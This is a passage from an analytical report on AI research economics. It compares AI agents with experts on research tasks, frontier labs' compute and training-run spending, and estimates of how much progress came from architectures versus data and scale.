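In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared newer models with experts on a wider range of problems. They wrote eight research tasks, including choosing training data and training language models, and kept them secret so that models could not have seen the answers. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code. Each run gets 40 hours on one H100.

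Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each. A model's compute multiplier is 2 if it reaches a result in 20 hours that takes the expert 40. Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, mostly for salary.

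This multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores, regardless of speed, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Agents' speed at reaching expert results is therefore improving much faster than their ability to exceed those results. If the multiplier of 2.3 applied to architecture search, an agent could get as much from $500 million of experiments as the best experts could from $1.15 billion. That would save a company a lot of money, but a factor of 2.3 is only about a third of an order of magnitude.

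Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 of their experiments, and found no component that was new to the literature. The experts produced none either. Most people and most of the better models combined known methods, so the result reflects the tasks, or how little can be invented in 40 hours of computing, more than a weakness peculiar to AI.

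### How far the gains extend

Agents' progress on a fixed problem usually slows as they spend more. METR found that for the newer models it tested, each doubling of the budget brought roughly the same gain. Going from $10,000 to $500 million takes about 16 doublings. Even if each doubling brought a generous 1 percent improvement, the total would be about 17 percent.

That is a very long extrapolation from one small program, and better models could change the curve. Fable 5 cut 280 steps in its first day and another 284 over the next 7.7 days, so its progress slowed considerably but had not stopped. In TasteVal, 21 percent of GPT-5's runs still improved their result in the last quarter of the budget, compared with 43 percent for Fable 5.1. Newer models can make good use of larger budgets, though no public experiment has spent close to $500 million.

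It is also unclear how well gains from small models carry over to large ones. Context-First DeltaNet beat its baseline at both model sizes that Liu and colleagues tested, but the gains differed a lot between the two.

| Measure | Gain at 150 million parameters | Gain at 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 3.1% lower | 1.9% lower |
| Common-sense questions | 0.3 points worse | 1.9 points better |
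| Finding facts hidden in a text | 4.0 points better | 0.4 points better |

At the larger size, the design's large improvement in finding facts, which had helped it win the search, almost disappeared. The design was still the best of the four on every kind of test, so the small trials had led to a good choice.

Even the larger models are tiny by current standards. The runs at 1.3 billion parameters took about 8e20 FLOP, roughly three million times less than the 2.5e27 FLOP that the trend implies for a frontier model in 2026. Muon shows that an idea from a 124-million-parameter model can still work in much larger models, but it is one success picked out after the fact. METR also cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, which small trials can miss.

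The choice of score may matter as much as the size of the model. When Liu and colleagues reran their search with prediction error as the only score, the winner was much better at predicting the last word of a passage but worse at retrieval and common-sense questions. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of their tasks, so the models had to devise their own measures of progress. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, that drop could be due to chance, but an agent searching for general AI would also have to devise its own measures, since nobody has a quick test of generality to give it.

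## What AI companies spend on training runs and on experiments

No published architecture search has cost close to $500 million, but AI companies spend far more than that every year on experiments and keep most of the results private. Stock market filings, documents that OpenAI showed to investors, and outside estimates of the compute used to train released models give a fair idea of the amounts. Training the models that customers use takes only a small part of the research money.

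### How fast the largest runs are growing

Hardly any leading company publishes the compute it used to train a model, so the figure of fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute rests on estimates. If a company has disclosed a model's parameter count and the amount of training data, Epoch AI can apply the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. It can also estimate compute from the number of chips used and how long they ran, if those are known. For many well-known models, neither kind of information is public, so Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute it knows. When its researchers checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

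The methods can disagree by about that much on a single model. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, seems to have taken 6.4e25 FLOP to train, according to an estimate based on its test scores. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI assumes that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s trained it for 90 to 165 days. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give about 185 million chip-hours, or 1.6e26 FLOP at 25 percent utilization, which is two and a half times the first estimate.

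Errors of this size hardly affect the trend, because frontier training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Even if the earliest estimates were 2.2 times too low and the latest 2.2 times too high, compute would still have grown almost fourfold a year. Epoch AI gives a range of fourfold to sixfold a year.

Missing data is a more serious problem. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that little is known about closed frontier models after early 2025, so the fivefold rate is partly an extrapolation for the most recent runs. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. It used about 5e26 FLOP, 24 times as much as GPT-4. No company has confirmed a run of 2.5e27 FLOP, the size that the trend implies for 2026.

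### Why cost rises although chips get cheaper

Chips give more performance per dollar every year, but companies increase the compute they use much faster. The growth in cost is the first rate divided into the second:

growth in cost = 5 ÷ 1.49 = about 3.4-fold a year

Suppose last year's largest run cost $100 million. This year's run uses five times the compute, which would have cost $500 million at last year's prices. A dollar now buys 49 percent more compute, so the run costs $336 million. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have actually grown 3.5-fold a year, close to the 3.4-fold increase in this example.

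*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gave an earlier, lower estimate, that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. It covered 45 models that had ranked among the ten largest when they came out. For each model, the researchers calculated how much of the chips' value the run had used up, added 23 percent for the network that connects the chips, and added the cost of electricity. When they used cloud rental prices instead, the growth rate was 2.6-fold a year and the costs were about twice as high.

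In three years, the cost of a $100 million run would grow to $1.4 billion at 2.4 times a year and to $4.3 billion at 3.5 times a year. Cottier and colleagues expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Grok 4 would have cost about $1.1 billion at the rents in the worked example, or perhaps $550 million by their main method. Starting from $550 million in mid-2025, the largest run would pass $1 billion by the spring of 2026 at either growth rate, somewhat ahead of their forecast. Renting the hardware for a run of 2.5e27 FLOP would cost about $5.6 billion.

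People have predicted before that rising costs would stop this kind of growth. In 2018, OpenAI calculated that the compute used in the largest AI projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, or grown about elevenfold a year. *On AI and Compute*, an essay from 2019, summarizes two replies from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Ryan Carey argued that the growth came mainly from higher spending and that within about two and a half years at most it would become too expensive even for companies as large as Google and Amazon. Ben Garfinkel agreed and added that if recent progress had needed that much extra compute, more compute would probably achieve less than people had thought.

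Carey was right that the elevenfold annual growth would not last. Had it continued from AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that took about 1e23 FLOP, the largest run in early 2023 would have been more than a thousand times the size of GPT-4's. Growth instead continued at fivefold a year. The essay guessed that a run of about 1e25 FLOP would come within five years even if growth slowed, and GPT-4 passed that mark in four, partly because computing became cheaper than expected. By the essay's estimate, such a run would have cost about $700 million in late 2019, but it costs $22 million at the rents in the worked example. Garfinkel's pessimism has held up less well, since language models have improved a great deal with more compute.

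### How research spending divides

The cost of a final training run leaves out most of what a company spends to develop a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that less than a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu later made the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

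| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

*The last column multiplies the two before it.*

Companies pay for a model's research months before releasing the model, so Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released over a period starting one quarter later. They estimated the compute behind each model and converted it to dollars. Utilization and chip prices are uncertain, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

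OpenAI's figure depends heavily on how its research compute is counted. News reports gave its 2024 spending as $3 billion on training, plus $1 billion on research compute that it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed the $1 billion was half of a cost spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute and reached $5 billion in total. If the cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs would be 8 percent. If the $1 billion was the full cost, the share would be 12 percent. The reports also relied partly on OpenAI's projections for the last months of the year.

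GPT-4.5 makes up most of OpenAI's $480 million. Using Epoch AI's range of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the middle estimate for that run is about $390 million. Combining all the low values gives $130 million, and combining all the high values gives $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure would be about a quarter of the spending on research compute.

For MiniMax, the main uncertainty is the cost of the video model Hailuo 02, for which Denain and Wu give a 90 percent interval of $5 million to $51 million. If they leave out the Hailuo models, the share spent on final runs falls to 12.2 percent, with an interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This figure is too low, because the $141 million still includes the experiments behind those models. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because the company disclosed only what it paid to outside computing services and left out its own machines.

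These shares measure spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so they account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. If OpenAI's final runs had 35 percent utilization and everything else had 15 percent, the two ends of Denain and Wu's range, final runs would account for about 20 percent of the FLOP. In every case, most of the compute went to work other than final runs.

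### What the rest of the compute is for

Architecture search is a small part of the remainder, possibly a very small part. The remainder also pays for tests of training data, optimizers and reinforcement learning, for models that generate data to train other models, and for finished models that the company decides not to release. It also covers practice runs, in which researchers train smaller versions of a planned model to find problems before the expensive run begins.

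Mistakes in a full-size training run are expensive, which explains much of this spending. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on why companies experiment before a long run: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing." The same article gives a possible example of what happens when a company relies more on size. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but was not clearly better than smaller rivals. Some people suspect that it lacked improvements other companies had found through experiments, but this is unconfirmed, and the models differed in many other ways.

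A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what works. Denain and Wu found some support for this, since MiniMax devoted a higher share to final runs. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude to use as training data. But Z.ai was also behind the leaders, and it devoted about as small a share to final runs as OpenAI did. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide error ranges, so it can't show whether followers need fewer experiments.

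### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Budgets have grown so quickly that the 2024 figures are already small by comparison. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) estimates Anthropic's computing bill at nearly $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. At the later rate, about $109 million a day, Anthropic would spend its 2023 total in about four days and the $500 million in the worked example in less than five.

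Anthropic got less computing for its money than this growth suggests. In the third quarter, $5.0 billion of its compute came from short-term contracts that cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones, according to the company's amended filing for its stock market listing, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

The quarterly total also includes the cost of serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Research compute therefore cost more than $4.4 billion in six months. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $4.1 billion in all of 2025, based on Anthropic's projections from that December.

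Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The company's president, Greg Brockman, gave the same figure in court testimony. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers, which implies it spent around $8 billion on research. If it keeps the same division, it will spend about $25 billion on research in 2026.

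By the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to chips equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, up from 103,000 two years earlier. At 25 percent utilization, those chips could perform the worked example's 2.2e26 FLOP in about six days.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of the company's research organization was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The top tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day. Over five days that comes to more than $35,000, over three times what METR allowed each agent in its speedrun test, even though METR's budget also covered the chips for experiments. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this spending has recently doubled about every month.

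These agents mostly write code, monitor runs and give technical help. They do very little high-level planning, and they are not running an architecture search on their own. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Still, each researcher who runs experiments was running more of them in August than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that it also had much more compute by then, so the agents may not account for all of the increase.

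### How this compares with the claim

Companies have already spent many times the sum in the claim on trying out designs and methods.

| Company and period | Research compute | Multiple of $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 10 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | 16 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 8 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | more than $4.4 billion | about 9 |

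Together these come to more than $21 billion. If final training runs took a quarter of that, a larger share than at any of the three companies Epoch AI examined, about $16 billion would remain. Architecture experiments would need only about 3 percent of the remainder to reach $500 million. None of these figures separates spending on architecture from other spending, but 3 percent seems a modest assumption.

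This weakens the strong form of the claim. Ofer thought a jump was especially plausible if nobody had run a search of similar size before. In total spending, the leading companies passed that size years ago by raising their budgets about three- or fourfold a year. Shah had expected such a gradual climb. If a few hundred million dollars' worth of trials were enough to find general AI, companies that spend that much on experiments in a week or two should have had a good chance of finding it.

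A defender of the claim can answer that the companies divided this money among thousands of experiments on different questions, most of them chosen by people, rather than spending it on one search. A single program that spent $500 million on about two million small trials, using each result to pick the next designs, might find architectures that no researcher would think to try. Nobody has published a search like that. A company that ran one and found nothing useful would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of published results is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

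How companies divide their money is more informative about the weak form. In 2024 OpenAI could have made its final training runs several times larger by cutting experiments, but it evidently expected the experiments to help more. Companies can misjudge this, and some experiments are preparation for the next run, but MiniMax and Z.ai made the same choice with far smaller budgets. These choices suggest that spending on experiments brings better models sooner, but they don't show that architecture search is a better use of the money than testing data or training methods.

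### Limits on further growth

Training runs cannot keep growing fivefold a year for long. One limit is time. Part of the growth has come from longer runs, and Epoch AI finds that training time has increased 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But a company that starts a run early has to use the chips and methods available then, while one that waits can use better ones. If chips and methods together improve at a rate g, a run of length L that ends on a fixed date achieves an amount of training proportional to

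L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed threefold a year and that chips improve 1.35-fold. Then g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.4 a year, and the best length is 8.6 months. The longest runs should reach that point around 2027, although the 90 percent interval stretches from 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, and with nothing else changed, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold.

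The number of chips at one site also limits the size of a training run. At 25 percent utilization, the 1.5 million H100 equivalents at Colossus 2 could complete a run of 2.5e27 FLOP in about 11 weeks. Meta's planned Hyperion data center should have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. A run five times larger would take all of them more than five months, and a run five times larger than that would take over two years. Companies would then have to spread a run over several sites or accept slower growth in run size.

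AI companies can also take chips from other users for a while. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach 80 percent in about five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

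Power has not stopped the growth so far. Cottier and colleagues calculated in 2024 that, on past trends, the largest AI supercomputers would need gigawatts of power by 2029. A site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, already has about 1.1 gigawatts. OpenAI's data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects to have more than 10 in 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a data center at $38 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so companies have to commit the money well before they know what they will need.

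Lenders have been willing to provide that money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Suppliers took on part of the risk. Investors lent $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips, and Broadcom, which helps make them, agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest, compared with 8.5 percent for the unprotected part. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure.

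The size of the world economy sets a firmer limit. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies use most of the world's AI compute, quadrupling compute every year would require this spending to more than double annually. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Progress would continue even if growth in compute slowed, because companies would still be adding better chips and could keep experimenting with the ones they had.

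None of these limits would prevent a $500 million search, which would cost about 0.05 percent of a year's spending on AI chips and data centers. They matter more for training the winning design, since a single run at 2.5e27 FLOP would cost about eleven times as much as the search.

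## How much of AI progress came from new architectures

Architecture search uses research compute that could otherwise go to experiments on data, training methods and model size. Past progress gives some idea of how much each of these four areas contributes.

Researchers compare improvements by how much compute they save. Suppose a model with an old design needs 1e22 FLOP to reach a certain prediction error, and a new design reaches the same error with 2.5e21. The compute-equivalent gain of the new design is

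1e22 ÷ 2.5e21 = 4

A company can use this gain to train an equally capable model with a quarter of the compute, or it can use the full 1e22 FLOP to train a model that would have taken about 4e22 FLOP with the old design.

### An estimate from published results

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted this formula to them:

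error = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−at) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the time in years. The exponential factors capture whatever made newer models better at the same N and D. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement each year, which is where the commonly quoted threefold rate comes from.

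Between 2014 and 2023, such improvements would compound to a 22,000-fold gain. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it contributed more. Ho and colleagues also estimated the gain from the transformer at 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

This method has serious weaknesses. Newer models were usually both larger and better designed, so the effects of size and design are hard to separate. The formula also doesn't distinguish better data from better algorithms, and it assumes that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this last assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Anson Ho, who wrote that analysis, calls the objection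 "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He still thinks progress is fast. His best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, including improvements made after the main training run.

### Taking the improvements out again

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested architecture changes experimentally. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the replacements made little difference. A newer way of marking each token's position reduced the compute needed 1.44-fold, and a newer function inside each layer reduced it 1.17-fold. The largest reduction, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that keeps signals in a stable range.

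The gains also overlapped. The separate savings from four changes made since 2017 multiply to 3.55-fold, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, because each tenfold increase in compute cut the avoidable part of its prediction error by about 19 percent, compared with about 14 percent for the LSTM.

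| Training compute | Transformer's gain over the LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| about 1e15 FLOP | 7.9-fold | measured |
| about 3e16 FLOP | 29-fold | measured |
| typical of 2017 | 77-fold | extrapolated |
| 1.3e22 FLOP, typical of 2023 | 352-fold | extrapolated |

*The measured rows use a modern transformer, and the last row uses an early one.*

The other change whose benefit depended on scale was to the balance between model size and training data, not to architecture. Companies had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, beat a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute on a quarter as much data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting this balance had reduced the compute needed 3.7-fold by 2023. This correction and the transformer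 together account for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the gain | Ho and colleagues | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.2-fold | 352-fold |
| Everything else | about 3,100-fold | about 10-fold |
| Total | 22,000-fold | 3,360-fold |

If training compute grew a million-fold, the transformer contributed about 8 percent of all progress on the left-hand figures and 27 percent on the right-hand ones, again on a logarithmic scale. The 352-fold gain depended on larger training runs as well as on architecture. If companies had kept training models at 1e15 FLOP, the transformer would have produced about an eightfold gain.

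The 352 is also very uncertain. The largest LSTM runs used only about 1e17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter can move the total gain from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more secure than the estimate of how large that advantage was in 2023.

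New architectures may account for more of AI progress than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. They credit mixture-of-experts designs, which divide a network into many parts and use only a few for each token, with a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies with much higher estimates, sevenfold at 1e22 FLOP in one and twentyfold at 1e20 FLOP in the other. These estimates conflict, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

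### Better data

Better data may explain much of what remains. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague named Han trained small models on combinations of seven published model recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 1e19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7, which includes gains from better optimizers and training schedules as well as architecture.

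All the recipes were transformers, so this comparison leaves out the largest architectural gain. It also misses improvements that help only at larger scales. Patel and Han point out that much of the work on models has gone into making large training runs possible by preventing failures that don't occur in small ones. Careful data filtering, by contrast, may help small models more than large ones. Still, the result is a good reason for a company choosing between experiments today not to spend everything on architecture.

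### What a small trial can miss

The transformer would have passed a cheap trial, because it already beat the LSTM by a wide margin at 1e15 FLOP, which costs a fraction of a cent at the rates in the worked example. A cheap trial is less likely to identify a design that starts out worse but improves faster as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but don't identify such a design.

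Their measurements show how much a search could lose this way. The transformer's gain over the LSTM grew about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a new design's gain over the transformer grew at the same rate, but the design needed twice the transformer's compute at 1e20 FLOP. A search that ranked designs by their scores at 1e20 FLOP would discard it, even though it would catch up with the transformer at about 6e20. At 2.5e27 FLOP, the training compute that the trend implies for a frontier model in 2026, it would need less than 1/300 of the transformer's compute.

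A better-designed search could catch it by testing each candidate at three compute budgets. The new design would need about 12 times as much compute as the transformer at 1e18 FLOP, 5 times as much at 1e19 and twice as much at 1e20, which is a clear trend. The two smaller trials add only 11 percent to the compute used on each candidate. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight old chips, so measuring a difference in slope this large costs a few hundred dollars.

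Smaller differences are much harder to see. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied Canon layers, which mix each token's information with that of the three tokens before it. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, about 8e20 FLOP, most differences between carefully tuned architectures were too small to distinguish from noise. They became visible with ten to twenty times as much text. At 8 billion parameters, a transformer with Canon layers matched an ordinary one's score on a test of general knowledge with about 30 percent fewer tokens, a 1.4-fold gain (1 ÷ 0.7).

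Allen-Zhu had predicted this from much smaller models. He trained networks with fewer than 100 million parameters on artificial tasks, each built to test one skill, such as multi-step reasoning. Each run cost a hundredth to a thousandth as much. If such tests work for other designs too, a cheap search could use them instead of prediction error. So far the evidence comes mainly from designs he developed with the same tests.

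Standard tests can also make the wrong design look better. In Allen-Zhu's experiments, models with linear attention matched or beat transformers on standard tests but were unreliable at finding a birth year in a text only 500 tokens long. An agent-run search for better linear attention could easily pick a model with this weakness if it measured only standard test scores.

Some ideas help less at larger scale. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a way of passing information between layers whose benefit shrinks as models grow or train for longer. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Researchers had the same problem in early attempts to transfer search results to larger models. A company that can afford large trials is therefore more likely to recognize a good architecture. Epoch AI's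 *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives this as one reason to doubt that companies with little compute will out-innovate the leaders.

### What individual innovations cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute it took to develop 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters). For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. The costs below convert his figures at the worked example's rate of 4.5e17 FLOP per dollar.

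| Innovation | What it does | Year | FLOP | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | relates all tokens through attention | 2017 | 4.0e19 | $89 |
| SwiGLU | changes a function inside each layer | 2020 | 5.6e20 | $1,200 |
| Grouped-query attention | reduces the memory that attention needs | 2023 | 1.9e21 | $4,200 |
| DeepSeekMoE | divides the network into many small experts | 2024 | 1.2e23 | $260,000 |
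| Multi-head latent attention | compresses attention's memory | 2024 | 1.6e23 | $350,000 |
| Multi-token prediction | trains the model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9e23 | $860,000 |
| All 36 innovations | | 2014 to 2024 | 1.5e24 | $3.3 million |

Nine of the 36 needed almost no training compute, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently. About half would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training used. Among those that needed a significant amount, the compute required grew 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4). If this continues, Barnett projects that the median one will need 1e24 FLOP by 2028, which would cost about $2.2 million.

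A budget of $500 million would pay for the experiments behind all 36 innovations about 150 times over. At the cost projected for 2028, it would still pay for about 220 new ones.

These figures underestimate the cost of discovery, because papers rarely report failed attempts and Barnett counted only the paper that introduced each idea. If every success had required a hundred failures of the same size, all 36 would have cost about $330 million, which is still within the budget. Testing at scale adds to the cost. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models to compare a handful of designs, and each run at 8 billion parameters cost roughly $100,000. Together, the 64 models took about 1.4e24 FLOP, nearly as much as all the experiments in Barnett's list.

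Barnett's results support the weak form of the claim more than the strong form. One useful innovation can save, in a large training run, many times the cost of its experiments. But if the experiments that introduced the transformer would cost $89 today, a lack of money for chips probably didn't delay it. Someone had to think of it, and extra compute helps with that only if a search program can generate ideas as good as people's.

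### Is architecture secondary?

Some people expect general AI to come mainly from larger training runs, a view called the scaling hypothesis. Its best-known advocate is Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer whom the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes as one of the first people to foresee the scaling of language models. Supporters think a simple network with enough compute and varied data will become general on its own, because learning to reason is eventually the best way to predict the data. In their view, the architecture has to keep improving as it grows, but beyond that, clever design matters much less than size.

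The history of AI is good evidence for this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the AI pioneer Rich Sutton observed that researchers repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems, and that simple methods with more compute repeatedly did better. In early experiments with transformers, each tenfold increase in compute cut the prediction error by about 11 percent, while making the network deeper or wider without changing its total size hardly mattered. Gundlach and colleagues found that error fell with added compute at nearly the same rate for an early transformer as for a modern one.

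Their LSTM results show why the hypothesis needs its condition about architecture. LSTMs also improve with scale, but much more slowly than transformers. They extrapolate that a transformer could match an LSTM trained with the compute typical of 2023 while using hundreds of times less compute. Researchers in 2016 could not have known how inefficient their best design was, and the same could be true of researchers today.

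The best argument for the opposing view is that current designs lack something important. Yann LeCun, who pioneered neural networks for recognizing images, argues that language models have no real understanding of the physical world and can't plan properly, and that predicting more text won't fix this. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, predicted in *The Best Way to Achieve AGI Is to Invent It* (Domingos and Casado, 2024) that "we do not need a trillion dollars to reach AGI at all." If the right idea would make training far cheaper, spending a trillion dollars on scaling would be a very bad investment.

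Allen-Zhu found a weakness of the kind this view predicts. He gave models three people's birth years, added statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asked for Bob's birth year. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. After training on a trillion tokens, no model with up to 8 billion parameters reliably did better than guessing. But larger models may learn to do this, and Allen-Zhu suggests putting such reasoning examples into the training data early, which wouldn't require a new architecture.

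The two views differ more about what is left to find than about the past. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped create AlexNet, has moved toward a position between the two. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he considers 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026.

Even a second invention as valuable as the transformer might not cause the jump that the strong form requires. A 352-fold gain equals about 3.6 years of growth in frontier training compute, well short of what AI Impacts counts as a moderate discontinuity. Such an invention would still be very valuable and could bring general AI years sooner.

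### What open-weight models changed in 2026

Most leading companies keep their architectures secret, but developers of open-weight models usually describe theirs. In 2026 these developers mainly worked on reducing the cost of processing long texts, which matters more now that AI agents read and write so much. When a transformer produces a new token, its attention mechanism uses stored information about the earlier tokens, called the cache. The cache grows with the text and takes up expensive memory.

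*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that is still a transformer. It compresses the cache by combining the entries of neighboring tokens, and some layers apply attention only to the most relevant of these combined entries. On a text of one million tokens, the larger version needs 27 percent as much computation per token and 10 percent as much cache as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V4 also carries information from layer to layer in a new way, and it uses Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun.

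*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model in which many layers share one cache, making the cache about a quarter the size of the earlier Flash model's. Most of the text a user supplies passes through only half of the layers, which nearly halves the computation needed to read it. The basic version performs about as well as the larger DeepSeek-V4 on knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters, though DeepSeek attributes this partly to better training data.

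Other developers have replaced full attention in some layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. Its developers compared two kinds of linear attention in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Kimi Delta Attention scored about 2 to 6 percentage points higher in mathematics than Gated DeltaNet. This trial was much larger than any in the agent-run searches, but it tested only a few candidates, all designed by people.

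There is no sign that an automated search found any of these changes. DeepSeek describes its designs as the work of its own researchers, building on published ideas. For example, the idea of letting text skip half of the layers came from YOCO, a 2024 paper.

Canon layers, which these models use, work much like the small filter that the Primer search added to attention. Allen-Zhu names Primer among the earlier designs that used such filters, and he points to two much larger open models that now include them, Inkling with 975 billion parameters and Marin with 535 billion. This shows that a search costing about $30,000 could find a part that is still useful in models thousands of times larger. The models' developers may not have gotten the idea from Primer, since people also arrived at it by other routes.

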